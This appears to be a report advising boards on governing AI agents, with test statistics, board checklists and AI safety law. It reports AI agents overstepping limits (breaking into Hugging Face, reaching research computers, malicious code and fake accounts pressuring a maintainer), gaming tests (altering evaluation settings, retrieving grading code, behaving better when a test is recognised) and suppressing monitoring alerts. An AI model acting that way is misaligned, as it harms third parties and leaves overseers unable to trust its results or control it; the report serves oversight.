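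The same agent can behave differently from one task to the next. Earlier automation followed steps that a programmer had written, but agents choose their own, and 80 per cent of Delinea's respondents could not always explain why a non-human identity had taken a privileged action. "Always" is a demanding standard, but agents' unpredictability limits what a test can prove. If an agent completes 100 test tasks without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or about 30 harmful actions in a month of 1,000 tasks. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks, which becomes less likely each time someone gives the agent a new job.

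A company may also not have a full list of its AI agents. *The Velocity Paradox* cites an EY poll of 500 American technology leaders, in which 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. Leaders can only estimate that share, because nobody registers a project that skips approval. An employee can also run an agent under her own login. Gerald Auger, a security specialist quoted by Delinea, says he then cannot tell from the network whether he is seeing the employee or her agent.

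Many companies already had forgotten accounts and excessive permissions before agents arrived, but executives now have a strong reason to tolerate them. Ninety per cent of Delinea's respondents said security teams faced pressure to loosen access controls for AI, though only a fifth called the pressure strong. Auger says that when a company switches off a control temporarily, nobody switches it back on. An executive who asked for a one-week exception in March may still believe in December that the control is working.

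### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). The company's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the thieves had prepared for months. They used sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools.

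Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, a board that prepares only for criminals with better AI would overlook the access it has given its own AI tools. In PwC's survey, the AI-enabled attacks that most worried leaders were AI-directed botnets, inputs that trick an AI system into wrong answers, and poisoned training data, all of which differ from the hijacking of an internal tool.

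A board could also learn too narrow a lesson from the theft. Restricting AI tools would not stop a fake recruiter from deceiving an employee, and the thieves might have found another route to the money. The theft also does not prove that Binance's executives had overrated the tool's security. They may have known about the risk and accepted it, or never considered it. Risk assessments from before October would help to show which explanation is right.

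### OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

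The error matters because isolation changes how much harm one agent's discovery can do. As an illustration, suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way around a safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 70%

If the 1,200 agents can talk to each other, all of them can use a security gap that only a few would find in isolation. A manager who judged the danger from a single agent's chance of success would greatly underestimate it, even if the estimate for that agent was accurate.

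The agents also interfered with the test. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Because the agents could alter the conditions that produced the test result, even an honest report of it might mislead directors, not only one that managers had softened, as can happen in an ordinary company.

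METR investigated what the agents did, so its findings do not show how sure OpenAI's executives had been that the isolation would hold. A company may isolate agents and still expect the isolation to fail occasionally. But OpenAI could have tested in advance whether it would hold, for example by checking whether one agent could leave a message that another could read.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", presenting it as a lesson for the future, but California's claim is about what the company should have expected beforehand. Almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards, so forecasts and internal warnings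 from before July would be the best evidence for either side.

### Doubts inside the AI companies

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

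OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe. OpenAI's July incident supports this last point, because the five agents reached the company's own research computers during internal testing.

This looks like the gap in the security surveys, where frontline managers were often less confident than executives. But Axios reported what many employees think without saying what share of them think it, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Neither company claimed in its response that the strongest models are safe to release. Executives may agree with their staff about the danger but disagree about what to do, for instance because they expect a rival to release a similar model anyway.

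As in the security surveys, a disagreement between executives and staff would not show who is right. Engineers who run the containment tests have seen the failures, but other employees may know of them only from colleagues. Executives may know of safeguards that most staff have not seen, but they also have more to lose from a delay.

Each company could test whether its executives see less risk than its staff by running the forecasting study proposed earlier with executives and a random sample of staff. Both groups might estimate the chance that a model will escape its test environment within two weeks, or that monitoring software will miss it if it does. If executives gave much lower estimates than staff, that would confirm the gap. If the forecasts matched, the dispute would be about how much risk to accept.

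### Models that recognise tests

A company can hide the date of a red-team test from its staff, but a model may work out from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested. AISI found this problem while investigating a failure in one of its own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

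When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore leaves open whether the newer models behave better everywhere or only when they recognise a test.

Suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of the situations it treats as real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in five, it will attack in 16.4 per cent of tests. If a newer version recognises four in five, it will attack in only 5.6 per cent of tests, although its behaviour in real situations has not changed.

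Recognition also reduces what a leader can learn from a clean result. Imagine an executive who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is safe. A safe model passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time if it does not recognise the test. A pass should then raise her estimate to 76 per cent. If an unsafe model recognises four tests in five, and passes those as often as a safe model would, it passes 82 per cent of the time overall. The same clean result now raises her estimate only to:

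0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.82) = 54%

That is as little as the chief executive in the earlier example learned from one year without a breach.

One AISI result suggests that recognizing a test may matter less than this. When researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. If it had attacked only because it thought the scenario was an exercise, that information should have reduced the attacks. However, the model may not have believed the researchers, and newer models may react differently.

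Testing a model is more reliable than asking it about its behaviour. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 often answered that such an attack would be harmful, yet it attacked anyway. Developers can get better evidence by comparing what a model does in tests with what it does in ordinary work, where it is less likely to treat the task as a test. Companies that deploy agents could do the same, but many lack the necessary records. In the EMA survey, 46 per cent could not easily and completely reconstruct what one agent had done over the previous 30 days.

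## What should a board ask for before and after it lets AI agents act?

A board should ask for evidence that could prove management wrong about an AI agent, both before the agent starts acting and afterward. Most of the questions require little technical knowledge.

A large company may run thousands of agents, so directors can't approve each one. They can set a threshold for board review, such as the ability to spend more than $10,000 a day or delete customer records, and have managers ask the same questions about the agents below it. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices and expects it to handle 100,000 tasks a month.

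### Before approval

| Question | Acceptable answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents do we have, and what can each one reach? | A list that an auditor has compared with login records, including what an agent can reach through other agents | A total, with no estimate of what it misses |
| Who answers for this agent? | One named manager who can switch it off | A committee or the supplier |
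| What can it do that nobody can undo? | A short list, with limits that other software enforces | "We have instructed it not to" |
| Who tested it? | Testers the board chose, who report directly to it | A demonstration by the team that built it |
| What did management expect the test to find? | Written probabilities, dated before the test | A forecast that appears after the result |
| Who disagrees? | The objection in the objector's words, with management's reply | "Everyone is comfortable" |

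The agent's owner needs the power to stop it immediately, and a deputy who can do so on nights and holidays. But an owner who can also accept the agent's risks without anyone else's approval may do so to protect a deadline. Someone else should have to agree to any risk above the board's threshold.

An instruction is a weak limit because an agent may ignore or misread it. A bank account that blocks any payment over $500 enforces that limit whatever the agent does. The account also needs a daily cap, since the agent could split a $5,000 invoice into ten payments of $500.

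The finance chief might write down a forecast of how likely testers are to get the agent to pay a false invoice within a week. If he says 5 per cent and they succeed on the first morning, the directors learn something about his judgement as well as the agent. They can score such forecasts over several tests.

Directors can ask better questions about a dissent when they read it in the dissenter's own words. A summary might mention "some concerns about fraud, now addressed", when the engineer who raised them wrote that the agent can't tell a supplier's new bank details from a criminal's, and that nobody has tested this. If she fears for her job, the board can receive her words with her role instead of her name, so that directors can still judge her expertise.

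### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give the invoice agent 1,000 tasks and see no harmful action. An agent that does harm in 0.3 per cent of tasks would still get through the test cleanly about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At 95 per cent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 0.3 per cent. A shortcut gives almost the same answer for any large number of clean trials:

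3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

At 100,000 tasks a month, that is up to 300 harmful actions. The 300 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But a director who hears "a thousand tests and no failures" is unlikely to imagine 300 a month. To bring the limit down to one a month, the testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes, above all, that the trials resemble real use. A thousand honest invoices reveal little about how the agent treats forged ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. The other assumptions can fail too:

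- **The trials are independent.** If the testers used 50 invoices 20 times each, and the agent always treats the same invoice in the same way, they really ran 50 trials. The limit is then about 6 per cent, or 6,000 harmful actions a month.
- **The testers notice every harmful action.** If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 600.
- **The board sees every test.** An agent with a true rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. Directors should ask how many tests came before the clean one.
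- **The agent stays the same.** A new model or an extra permission makes the old result much less informative.

Another 1,000 clean trials would halve the upper limit to 150 harmful actions a month. The $500 cap on payments may protect the company more, because 300 wrong payments could then cost at most $150,000. Without a cap, a single wrong payment could cost more than that.

### After approval

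| Question | Acceptable answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What incidents and near misses have we had? | A count, and for each serious one, whether a control or luck prevented harm | None, from a busy agent |
| How long do we take to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it? | Times from unannounced drills, including the failures | "We have an off switch" |
| Which fixes are late? | A list by age and owner, on which only auditors can mark a fix as done | A percentage complete |
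| Which agents turned up that were not on the list? | A number from a search by someone outside the team | None, because nobody searched |

At 100,000 tasks a month, the invoice agent completes about 2.3 a minute. If staff take four hours to notice a problem and another hour to stop the agent, it completes nearly 700 more tasks in that time. Directors can judge whether the company could survive if all 700 were wrong.

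The drill should include an agent that has suppressed its own monitoring alerts. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company should therefore keep its logs and its off switch where the agent can't reach them.

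The first search will probably find many unlisted agents, and the board should welcome that. It should worry more about unregistered agents that staff created after the company began requiring registration. Approval should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the agent gets a new model or new access. Otherwise, a permission that directors granted for one task may cover ten others a year later.

### Evidence and inference

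The case for independent testers is the best supported, with evidence from the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors and CISA's red-team tests. Neither concerns AI agents, but the auditors' conflict of interest also arises when a team chooses who tests its own agent.

The evidence for the near-miss question comes mainly from Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, and one of the cybersecurity experiments had a result in the opposite direction. The request for dissent in the objector's own words is based on role-plays in which the messenger's credibility affected whether leaders listened. Forecasters improved modestly with training in a large trial, but they were predicting world events. Arrakis's data show that companies forget agents, but not that a better list prevents harm.

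The advice to ask for a named owner, an expiry date and limits on irreversible actions is inferred from how such failures happen and how losses add up. Nobody seems to have compared boards that ask for these things with boards that don't.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

Companies that build the most advanced models have legal duties that most companies using agents do not. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

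| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff concerns | Anonymous internal channel, with reports to directors every quarter | No new protection | Companies promise not to retaliate |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Part of a wider risk assessment |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
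| Outside evaluators | Developer must describe how it uses them | Developer must describe how it uses them | Expected, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

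Of these rules, SB 53's internal channel comes closest to a direct line from staff to the board. An employee responsible for handling the most serious risks can report a danger anonymously, and the company must tell the employee every month what it has done about it. The company must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

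This may not give the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns, because a frightened employee may report nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is too optimistic in saying that it ensures one. The institute also notes that it is unclear which employees may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and that contractors and outside evaluators have no protection. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company that punishes a whistleblower risks a state fine of only $10,000, although the employee can also sue.

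The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's act has no whistleblower rules of its own. But the state's general labour law already protects employees and contractors, including when they report dangers to public safety. The final act also dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Directors who see only the incidents their company must report to a state will be unaware of many near misses. Both laws treat an incident as critical if it causes death or injury in certain ways, or if it causes harm through a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An incident is also critical if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the catastrophic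 risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July break-in qualifies.

The laws also forbid developers from making materially false statements about these risks, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An executive who sincerely and reasonably overestimates the company's safeguards therefore violates neither ban. But a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework breaks the law, regardless of what its executives believed.

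Under the EU code, a signatory can meet its commitment on responsibilities by giving oversight to a board committee, such as the audit or risk committee, and having someone like the head of internal audit check the company's work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules.

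### Will federal law override the states?

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Illinois's law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Several proposals would replace this patchwork. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July its sponsors backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards and require independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan,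 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but says they could lead to a federal standard. Such a standard might add the audits that California and New York lack. It might also remove California's reporting channel to directors, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A board that values the channel can still keep it voluntarily.

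New York is still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act, so directors should not assume that a regulator has checked what their company files. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

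### Who briefs the board at AI developers?

Developers' safety documents mostly leave it to executives to brief the board. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who decide whether safeguards are good enough. The board's safety and security committee can demand reports and review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model. If the model needed a review, they first had to send the board the underlying report and the internal and outside feedback on it. This is better than a summary because directors can read the criticism themselves. Staff could report violations anonymously to the safety officer, or to a director if the report concerned that officer. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework,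 such deployment decisions went to internal councils.

None of the three documents gave outside evaluators the right to take their findings directly to directors. Companies often revise these documents, but a board does not have to wait for a revision. It can include that right in each evaluator's contract, along with the right to meet alone with a board committee.

### Directors' duty of oversight

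Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Since the Caremark case in 1996, shareholders have been able to prove a breach by showing either that directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Poor judgement is not enough, so such claims rarely succeed.

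In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one such shareholder lawsuit go ahead. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. The shareholders alleged that managers had received reports of contamination, but that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety and did not hear about them.

Shareholders have had less success with claims about cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed one against the directors of the hotel company Marriott in 2021 and another against SolarWinds' directors in 2022. In both cases the shareholders failed to show that directors had acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly letting the company break the law. In the SolarWinds case, the court also distinguished breaking the law from failing to manage a business risk such as an attack by outside criminals.

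SB 53 and the RAISE Act could make it easier to sue an AI developer's directors, because developers are now subject to specific safety laws. A director who ignored an employee's warning of a violation would find it hard to plead ignorance later. This is an inference, and Delaware's courts do not seem to have decided such a case about AI. For companies that only use agents, the SolarWinds decision is probably the better guide. Their directors could avoid liability without asking most of the questions above.

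### Objections

Independent tests cost money and delay useful agents. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and holds up for two months an agent that would save $50,000 a month, for a total of $200,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost $5 million, and the test would find it 60 per cent of the time, the test is worth:

0.10 × 0.60 × $5 million = $300,000

The company should pay for the test. But if payment limits cap the loss at $150,000, the test is worth only $9,000, and the company should rely on the limits and let the agent start. A board can therefore save its testing budget for agents whose losses it can't cap.

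Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Pentagon suspended its outside assessments partly because it had too few assessors, and the EU code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. Auditors from another part of the company, or another developer's AI model, could do some of the work. They are less independent than an outside firm or less able to judge what matters to the business, so directors should put less weight on a clean result from them.

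Directors without technical expertise can tell that a forecast is missing, but they may not know whether 1,000 trials resemble real use. The board can pay an outside adviser to assess that. The earlier evidence that directors with IT degrees help reduce incidents suggests that recruiting one would be even better.

The most serious objection is that managers will learn to write acceptable answers, and directors will then feel safer. Geller reports that EY warned in its September survey, "Formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing." A complete set of answers is itself a measure of activity, and a company with dangerous agents could produce one.

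Directors can reduce this risk by having an auditor test a few randomly chosen answers each quarter. She might time the named owner switching off the invoice agent, or attempt a $501 payment from the agent's account. If one answer in five is false and her checks are reliable, testing five gives her about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer.
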